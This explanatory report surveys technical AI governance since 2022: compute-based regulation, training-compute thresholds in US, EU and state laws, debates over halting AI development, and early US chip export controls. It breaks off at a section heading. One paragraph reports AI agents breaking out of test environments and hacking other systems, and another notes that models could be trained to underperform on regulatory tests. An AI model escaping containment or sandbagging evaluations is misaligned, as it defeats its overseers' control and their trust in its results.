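# What Technical AI Governance Research Has Delivered Since 2022

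## What technical AI governance research is and what counts as a result

Technical AI governance research is technical work meant to help governments and others oversee artificial intelligence (AI). Its products include ways of measuring AI development, rules built on those measurements, and devices that check whether developers follow the rules. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) introduced the field under this name and mapped its unsolved problems. It defines "technical" as work in the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and related fields, and "governance" as the processes and structures through which people make, carry out and enforce decisions about AI.

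In their account, such research can help in three ways. First, it can identify problems that call for a policy. For example, someone who tracks progress in AI video generation can warn officials early about deepfakes. Second, it can inform a choice between policies, such as requiring developers to register their systems or requiring them to disclose information, where the better option may depend on technical details. Third, it can supply tools for enforcing or complying with a rule, such as a test that lets an outside auditor examine a model without seeing its inner workings.

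The field is close to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Reuel and Bucknall's group distinguishes the two because governance work does not aim to make a system safer directly. For example, a chip that reports how much computation a developer has run informs the regulator but does not change how safe the resulting model is. The group cautions that many of the tools it lists are speculative. Some could also be misused, since hardware that reveals the largest private AI projects to a government might let it watch ordinary users too.

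The best-known branch of technical AI governance research is model evaluation, which tests what a model can do and how it can go wrong. Other branches deal with auditing training data, giving outside researchers access to models, tracing AI-generated content, and protecting models from theft. Another covers computing power and hardware. All six cases below come from that branch because their path into legal texts can be traced. When a regulation names a quantity of computation or a level of chip performance, anyone can compare that figure with earlier papers. This selection leaves out research that changed what companies do without being written into law.

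This work is useful to officials. In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) compared policy documents from the EU, the US and China with the state of the art and found requirements that depended on tools nobody had built. For example, both the EU and the US wanted developers to report large training runs, but no method existed for verifying that a developer was training a large model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes much the same criticism of policies that rely on hardware controls.

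### Compute, and why it attracts regulators

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI model. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. People often confuse total FLOP, which measures how much arithmetic a job took, with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a machine works.

Training a language model takes about six FLOP per weight (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Two of the six run the token through the model, and four work out how the weight should change. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at 40% of their peak would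 finish the training in about 17 days.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the fullest case for governing AI through this input. Part of it is that compute matters so much. The amount used to train notable systems had doubled about every six months since 2010, and developers kept paying because more compute reliably brought more capable models. The rest of the case is practical:

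- Large-scale compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before anyone counts the cooling, and it sits in an industrial building that needs permits and a power supply.
- An owner can withhold it. While one customer uses a chip nobody else can, and the owner can always cut the connection.
- Regulators can count it, both as a number of chips and as operations per second.
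- Few firms make it. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips; it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds; and Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-center AI chips.

Data, algorithms and finished models don't have these advantages to the same degree, because anyone who obtains a copy can make another. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

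The market figures date from 2024 or before, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) still describes the supply chain as extremely concentrated, with the vast majority of AI computing power in relatively few large data centers. The case is weaker where it links compute to danger. Sastry and colleagues concede that training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, that some specialized models may be dangerous with very little compute, and that better algorithms keep lowering the amount a given capability requires. Counting chips also reveals little about how they are used, since most data centers run other work alongside AI.

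A company can buy chips and install them in its own data center, as Meta and Google do. More commonly, developers rent chips from a cloud provider and use them over a network. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the rental business. A rule about shipping chips across a border does not, by itself, restrict a foreign customer who rents chips that never move. The cloud provider can at least see who the customer is and cut off access, whereas a chipmaker has no such control over a chip it has sold and may not even know where it is.

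### Who does the research

Seven organizations produce much of the work on compute and hardware.

- The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a research nonprofit that began at the University of Oxford. Its staff helped write the Sastry report, and Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, summarized it for GovAI's readers.
- RAND, a US research organization with a long history of defense work, studies AI and chips as questions of national security.
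- The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank on defense and foreign policy, and an early advocate of building governance features into chips.
- The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, is known for detailed studies of the chip supply chain and of China's AI sector.
- The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a younger think tank that works on chip smuggling and chip security.
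- Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, part of the Oxford Martin School, concentrates on international coordination and the technical means of verifying it.
- The technical governance team at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, studies how states could verify an agreement to restrict AI. In June 2026 it published work on detecting hidden training runs from the signals that chips give off in normal operation.

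The seven are less independent of one another than the list suggests. Lennart Heim, Markus Anderljung, Robert Trager and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both the Sastry report and the Reuel and Bucknall paper. The field also overlaps with the industry its researchers hope to see regulated. Five of the Sastry report's nineteen authors gave OpenAI as their affiliation.

### From paper to effect

A published proposal is an output. For example, MIRI's team lists eight comments on government proposals between March 2024 and May 2025, which is evidence of effort but doesn't show whether officials changed any text in response. Each of the six cases therefore needs to be placed on a scale that extends beyond outputs.

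| Stage | What has to have happened |
|---|---|
| Published | Researchers have described the idea in enough detail for an official to act on it |
| Taken up by officials | A government document, speech or consultation uses the idea |
| Formally proposed | An agency has issued draft text, or a legislator has introduced a bill |
| Enacted | The body with the power to do so has signed, issued or passed the text |
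| In force | Somebody has a legal duty under it now |
| Enforced | An authority has inspected, refused a license, imposed a penalty or otherwise acted on a breach |
| Shown to have an effect | Someone has measured a difference from what would have happened without it |

Cases can skip stages, and they can go backward when a government revokes a rule. A company can require a measure for its own products or customers, which counts as adoption even without a law. Reaching a late stage does not prove that the research caused the progress.

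Legal texts differ in whom they bind and how easily they can be revoked. A US executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. Congress does not vote on it, and it can bind private companies only where the Constitution or an existing statute gives the president that power. The next president can revoke it with a signature, as Trump did in January 2025 with Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's order on AI.

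A proposed rule is an agency's draft regulation. The agency publishes it, collects comments, and may then issue a final version, rewrite it or let it lapse. The draft has no binding force unless a final version takes effect. An interim final rule, by contrast, takes legal effect while the agency is still collecting comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, often issues interim final rules because export-control law exempts it from the usual duty to consult first. Such a rule may give companies a later compliance date, so it can be law for months before anyone has to obey it.

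To become an act of Congress, a bill needs a majority in both the House and the Senate and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. An act is the hardest of the American instruments to get and to undo. A bill that has passed only one chamber has no legal force. Bills still pending when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

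The European Commission can use a delegated act to supplement or amend non-essential parts of an EU law passed by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. The act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a set period. This procedure suits technical figures that quickly become outdated, such as a compute threshold.

### Why the record matters

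Some researchers now have more hope for this work than for alignment research. MIRI (2024) judged it very unlikely that alignment research would advance fast enough to prevent human extinction from smarter-than-human AI. The institute had worked on alignment since around 2003, and its leadership had concluded in 2020 that its most recent research push had largely failed. It continued some alignment research but prioritized policy and public communication to seek an international halt. It thought this effort was also very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than the alternatives.

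In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team argue that developers are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Companies cannot yet fix far easier problems, such as jailbreaks, the inputs that trick a model into doing what its developer tried to prevent. In their view, nobody could correct a failure with superintelligence, so development has to stop until alignment is solved. It has to stop worldwide, because if only the US paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Rival states will not trust each other to comply, but they can inspect chips. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴,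 and forbid groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities.

If alignment research will come too late, a working way to count chips or verify a training run is worth more than another alignment result. That premise is open to dispute. One reader of MIRI's announcement replied that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, which makes their failure weak evidence that the problem is out of reach. Inside MIRI, Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the emphasis on public messaging. She wanted more technical research to support safety standards, and expected persuading decision makers at AI companies to achieve more than regulation within one to three years.

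Barnett's argument depends on less pessimistic assumptions. A government that sees no reason to restrain AI today may want the option later, and some developments would permanently remove that option. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Its weights might fit in about a terabyte of storage, and no state could prove to another that it had deleted every copy, so governments would need to act before the training run.

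The main objection to restraint is that it only provides more time. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith asks, "But time for what?" Carlsmith works at Anthropic, writes in a personal capacity, and supports efforts to make slowing down possible. But delay prolongs the world's exposure to other risks that safe superintelligence might remove. For illustration, Carlsmith puts the risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1% a year. On that figure, a year's delay reduces the total risk if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. That is easy to achieve while people are making progress on alignment. If nobody is, the risk from misaligned AI may not fall at all, and the delay does more harm than good. Carlsmith therefore rejects the idea that safety researchers should drop technical work and campaign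 only for a ban.

MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would use the time gained by a halt to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter people could solve alignment. Carlsmith expects most versions of that to take more than a decade and doubts that a halt could last so long. Barnett's own figures give some support to that doubt. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction per year in the compute needed for a given capability. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years at the slower rate and in under fourteen months at the faster one. States could respond by lowering the compute threshold or restricting research into algorithms, but research is much harder to inspect than a data center. Compute controls look better suited to a halt of years than of decades, which makes it more important that alignment work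 continues during the halt and that governments have the controls in force before they need them.

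## Training-compute thresholds in law

A training-compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Nearly all the thresholds lawmakers have chosen so far are 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. The duties are mostly about information. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold may have to notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous capabilities, publish a safety plan or report serious incidents. Unlike MIRI's draft agreement, the laws discussed here do not ban training runs above a certain size.

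### Estimating a model's training compute

The usual estimate allows six FLOP per weight, or parameter, for each training token. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That figure is almost four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and a little over a third of the 10²⁶ in American laws. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a large public database of AI models, also lists it.

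Another method estimates compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that peak they actually reached. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that speed, training Llama 3.1 405B would have taken 20,000 A100s ten weeks. It would take longer in practice because training never reaches the peak. The European Commission (2025) included both methods in an annex to its guidelines on the AI Act.

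Developers can do this arithmetic before training starts, since they plan the model's size and data in advance. Outsiders often can't, because many companies no longer publish either number. In those cases, Epoch estimates compute from benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. On models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, but the benchmark method put it above, at 1.5 × 10²⁵. A regulator has better figures for developers who report honestly, but to find one who hasn't reported, it would have to rely on estimates like Epoch's or on records from cloud providers.

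Definitions of training compute also differ on which computation to count. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes all computation meant to enhance the model before release, such as fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific dataset) and generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main run on a large general dataset, because the link between compute and performance was measured for pre-training, and because other companies may fine-tune the same model many times, so the total would have to be recounted each time. In 2024 the choice made little difference, since fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. It matters more now that developers use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model tries tasks and gets rewards for success.

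### A filter, and the objections to it

Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should use compute thresholds as an initial filter to pick out a few models for closer examination. They reason that more compute lowers a model's loss (its error when predicting text), lower loss tends to bring new capabilities, and some capabilities make serious harm possible. They accept that each of these links is loose, which makes compute a very crude proxy for risk. In their view, a developer's obligations for a model should mostly depend on the results of the closer examination.

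Other regulators already use size thresholds for screening. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they pose to society. The threshold is easy to check and leaves out thousands of small websites, although crossing it does not in itself make a platform dangerous.

Compute has several practical advantages as a filter. A cloud provider can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips cost about $7 million for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run and about $70 million for a 10²⁶ FLOP run, so a high threshold exempts universities and most startups. And a developer who avoids the threshold by using less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model.

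Pistillo and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, explain why testing directly for dangerous capabilities is a poor way to decide which models to regulate. The tests can only happen after the developer has built the model, there is no standard set of them, and outsiders cannot easily verify the results. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests that trigger regulation. Even honest testers find it much easier to show that a model has a capability than that it lacks one.

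Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. Neither the US nor the EU explained why it chose its number over a larger or smaller one. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so any number would have been hard to justify. Known harms such as toxic output and leaks of private data already occur in models far below both thresholds. Hooker also warns that if the law doesn't specify how to count FLOP, developers will count in whatever way suits them.

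Hooker's main evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. For instance, Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, a model from Abu Dhabi with more than 22 times as many parameters. But the parameter gap overstates the difference that matters for the laws, which count compute. Meta trained Llama on around 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the six-FLOP formula, Llama took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP and Falcon 3.8 × 10²⁴, about five times as much. The example shows that better data and methods can make up for a fivefold difference in compute, which is a problem for any fixed compute threshold, but it doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering.

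Hooker headed the research arm of Cohere, which sells AI models, and Cohere turned the essay into a primer for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*. The primer calls for thresholds that change over time and a clearer way to count FLOP. Hooker herself proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of each year's models, together with an index of several risk measures.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what a threshold is for. Efficiency gains are gradual, and a regulator can respond by adjusting the threshold. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that the argument depends on which duty the threshold triggers. A rule that stops a company from releasing a model needs careful cost-benefit analysis, whereas a duty to register a large model has hardly any downside. Until governments can evaluate models well themselves, there may be no workable alternative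 to compute thresholds. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that new dangers will probably appear first in the language models trained with the most compute, because those have consistently been the most advanced.

These replies deal well with false positives, because a developer whose harmless model crosses the threshold only has to fill in some forms and run some tests. They are much weaker on false negatives, because a dangerous model below the threshold may not be examined at all. Hooker's point about false negatives is the part of her critique that has held up best.

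### The American thresholds

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, contained the first compute threshold in law. Companies had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including models still in training or only planned. They also had to report how they protected the weights and what they found in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Separate provisions covered large computing clusters and foreign customers of American cloud providers.

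For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the order set a much lower threshold of 10²³ operations. Heim and Koessler were unsure that this made sense. Specialized biology tools depend more on data quality, and few studies have measured how they improve with compute. They also need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to cover them would apply to a great many developers.

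In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to make the reporting regular, but President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before BIS had issued a final version. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released a month after the revocation, as the first model in its data to pass 10²⁶ FLOP. The general threshold was therefore in force for almost fifteen months without the release of any publicly known model above it, although training Grok-3 may have triggered the duty to report work in progress. An export rule of January 2025 also used 10²⁶ FLOP as a limit for model weights.

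In February 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. The cost test would have kept smaller developers exempt as computing became cheaper. A version that someone else fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have counted as a new model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message he wrote, much as Hooker had argued, that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security, since smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous.

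A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ threshold but requires much less of developers. The total includes compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Every developer of a model above the threshold must publish basic information when releasing it and report critical safety incidents. Developers have heavier duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, only if they and their affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue the previous year. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. Starting in 2027, the state's technology department will advise the legislature each year on whether to update these definitions.

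New York's RAISE Act originally used a cost test like SB 1047's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The amended version, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, combines a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with the $500 million revenue test. Illinois has since adopted a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states together because their laws all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

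South Korea also chose a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Its AI Basic Act came into force on January 22, 2026, and the implementing decree uses that amount of cumulative training compute as a criterion for which systems carry extra safety duties. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

### The EU's 10²⁵

The AI Act, adopted in June 2024, has the lowest general threshold and the most demanding duties. Article 51 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk," roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the company learns that it will. It must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its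 infrastructure from attack.

A company may contest this presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it, based on factors such as the number of users and the quality of the training data. On paper, the Act comes close to the filter that Heim and Koessler recommend. It also provides a way to correct false negatives, which the American laws mostly lack, but the Commission has to notice the model first.

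The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 added a lower threshold that helps determine which models count as general-purpose. It is set at 10²³ FLOP and applies to models that can generate language, or images or video from text. An earlier working paper had suggested 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the drafts. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission's experts looked at eight small models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, which had taken 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. They settled on roughly the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a very large dataset, which would be nearly 17 trillion tokens by the six-FLOP formula.

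The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. The modifier normally takes on a provider's duties only if the change used more than a third as much compute as the original training, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the modifier cannot find out how much compute the original training used and the original is a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Few modifiers will reach either threshold, since fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

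The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed many of its other obligations. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the systemic-risk duties stayed on schedule. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began.

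On December 4, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other systems. These cases would be about containment and security. A compute threshold can bring a company's model under the regulator's authority, but it does not determine whether the company did anything wrong.

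| Law | Line for general models | Test beside it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | 10²⁶ | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| AI Act (EU) | 10²⁵ | None, but the Commission can add models below the line | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| SB 1047 (California) | 10²⁶ | Training compute costing over $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million, for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
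| RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million | Signed, takes effect January 2027 |
| AI Basic Act decree (South Korea) | 10²⁶ | No revenue test | In force since January 2026, with a grace period for fines |

### How many models are above the lines

Epoch's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP runs to about mid-2025 and contains 33 models. Another 22 probably fall below the threshold, but Epoch could not rule them out. Epoch rates its compute estimates as high-precision for only nine of the 33. One of the nine, Inflection-2, was trained with a reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost exactly the threshold.

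Two models on the list have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, is clearly over. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is a guess. Epoch AI enters 1.5 × 10²⁶ but thinks the true figure could be between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶. A separate Epoch summary adds Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch knows of, at about 5 × 10²⁶. The number of models above 10²⁶ is almost certainly higher by now, since developers have released several new generations and often keep their compute secret. In May 2025 Epoch projected about 30 notable models above that line by the start of 2027, with a range from 10 to 80 depending on investment, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

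*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) similarly forecasts 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, with the number added each year also rising. The Commission's evaluation unit began work with about one person for each model on Epoch's mid-2025 list. It would need to grow about fivefold by the end of 2028 to keep that ratio.

The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported that it would brief member states in September on its plans for an update (*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. Nine months later, Bertuzzi called the threshold outdated and reported that the Commission had still not committed to changing it (*AI model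 providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). No revision had appeared by early December 2026.

### Why a fixed line goes out of date

Epoch estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The EU's threshold is about half the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and about a fiftieth of that used to train Grok 4. The computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has also grown, doubling every 2.1 years in a study cited by Heim and Koessler. The threshold therefore covers more and more models, from companies further and further behind the leaders.

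Better algorithms create the opposite problem because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Even at the slower of Barnett's two rates, a threefold reduction each year, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP when EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ three years later. If lawmakers were worried about what models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could do, they now have reason to worry about models trained with far less.

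Whether to raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on its purpose. A government that wants to watch the most advanced models should raise it as those models grow. One that worries about a particular capability, such as help with making a biological weapon, should lower it as that capability takes less compute to achieve, unless society has found a defense. The AI Act leans toward the first purpose, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler conclude that the threshold has to move with those models. Hooker's percentile would adjust it automatically, but a model could then drop out of regulation because its rivals had improved, even though it was no safer.

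Another idea is to measure "effective compute," which adjusts for algorithmic progress much as economists adjust prices for inflation. The law might specify 10²⁵ FLOP at 2023 levels of efficiency. Pistillo and colleagues point out that there is no agreed way to calculate the adjustment. Developers would therefore be unsure whether they had crossed the threshold, and certainty about that is the main attraction of using compute.

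A developer can deliberately stay under the threshold through distillation, which trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher." Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how the student can be nearly as capable as its teacher even if its own training uses less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission could still classify the student as a systemic-risk model based on its capabilities. New York's legislators tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute.

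Compute used after training poses a harder problem. A model can produce a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best result. Both use compute each time someone runs the model, but neither adds to its training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this extra compute could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it, which threatens the whole approach. The amount of extra compute also depends on the user, so the same model could match one above the threshold for some customers but not others.

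This has limits. The same paper notes that returns tend to level off until researchers find new techniques, so an older model could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal running compute. Heim and Koessler also expected in 2024 that improvements after training would rarely let a model catch up with one that had tens or hundreds of times more pre-training. They suggested adding a safety buffer by setting the threshold at about a tenth of the level that seems dangerous today. That would help against modest gains, but it would also cover many more models, which France and Germany object to.

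*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines several of these gaps but argues for keeping the thresholds and drafting them better, because they make it easy to identify potentially dangerous models. However, any other rule that relies on the same threshold has the same weaknesses. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* notes that SB 1047 would have required data centers to check the identity of customers who used enough compute to train a covered model. A developer who could train a dangerous model with less compute than that would have avoided the check too.

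### The partial turn away from compute

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 identifies the models it covers by their scores on capability benchmarks. This avoids the problems that distillation and compute used at run time pose for training-compute thresholds, since a capable model scores well however its developer made it. But benchmarks have the difficulties that Pistillo and colleagues listed: results vary with the choice of tests, a developer can train a model to score low, and nobody knows the score until the model exists.

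Two days later Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act that kept the compute threshold. According to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the draft's main duties would have applied to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among these companies. Hendrix also cites lawyers at DLA Piper, who say the draft appears to draw on the three state laws.

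The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) says the Act's obligations depend on what a system can do. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), which relies on the sponsors' summary, says they vary with the size of the developer. Both accounts may be right, if capability determines which models are covered and size determines how much their developer has to do.

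In December 2026 the AI policy publication Transformer reported on a revised FRONTIER Act and two competing proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three is law, but each would let the government block dangerous models. The choice of filter would therefore matter more than it did under Order 14110, because a false positive could delay a product instead of just generating a report.

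Congress is still considering compute thresholds. In October 2026, David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked another draft bill circulating there, which he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft classifies models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems, and Sacks argued that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Epoch's projections support his concern about scope, but a revenue test or an annual review of the threshold would address much of it.

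*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies instead of models. The rules would apply to companies that exceed a threshold for something like annual spending on AI research and development. Many of the risks come from how a company works as a whole, including how it secures its model weights and what it does with unreleased models. A company-wide rule would cover these activities, and a company couldn't escape it by distilling a model or shifting compute from training to use.

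The $500 million revenue tests in California and New York are a step in this direction, although revenue is a poor substitute for research spending. A startup with billions from investors and nothing to sell would fall below a revenue threshold while it trained one of the largest models in the world. A spending test would cover that startup but, like a compute threshold, would miss a small team that builds a dangerous model cheaply. To cover such models, a regulator needs the power to designate individual models by their capabilities, as the European Commission can, and enough skilled staff to find them.

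## Export controls on AI chips

Export controls require companies to get a government license before they send certain goods abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to limit China's supply of the chips that train and run AI models. Unlike training-compute thresholds, which mostly require developers to report and test, chip controls can block a sale, so a small change in a technical definition can cost a chipmaker billions of dollars.

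BIS writes these definitions. They apply even to chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, because the US claims authority over certain foreign goods made with American technology or equipment.

### The October 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) aimed to restrict China's use of advanced computing for military modernization, including nuclear weapons, and for surveillance. A chip needed a license for China if it met both of these tests:

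- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more.
- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to 4,800 or more.

BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial, so an exporter could expect a refusal.

Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number in a calculation. A chip can typically do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives about the same score either way. BIS now calls this score total processing performance (TPP):

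TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The A100 was Nvidia's flagship chip when BIS was preparing the rule. Its data sheet (Nvidia, 2021) lists 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992. The speed on 8-bit numbers is 624 trillion, which gives the same TPP. The chip's links to other chips ran at exactly 600 GB/s. The A100 was therefore 4% above the TPP limit and exactly at the link-speed limit, so BIS very likely looked at this data sheet when it chose the numbers.

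The rule tested interconnect speed because no single chip can train a large model. Thousands of chips share the work and exchange intermediate results, and if the links between them are slow, the processors sit idle. But the rule covered only chips that met both tests, so Nvidia needed to get below just one. According to Lenovo Press, which publishes guides to Lenovo's servers, the A800 that Nvidia sold in China differed from the A100 only in its links, which ran at 400 GB/s. The rule also covered chips that could be reprogrammed to reach 600 GB/s. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls* quotes Nvidia as saying that the A800 could not be. Nvidia then made a similar version of the A100's successor, the H100, and called it the H800.

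The slower links were a modest handicap. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers scheduled the work so that the chips kept calculating while data moved between them. V3 rivaled leading American models of the time.

### Performance density and the H20

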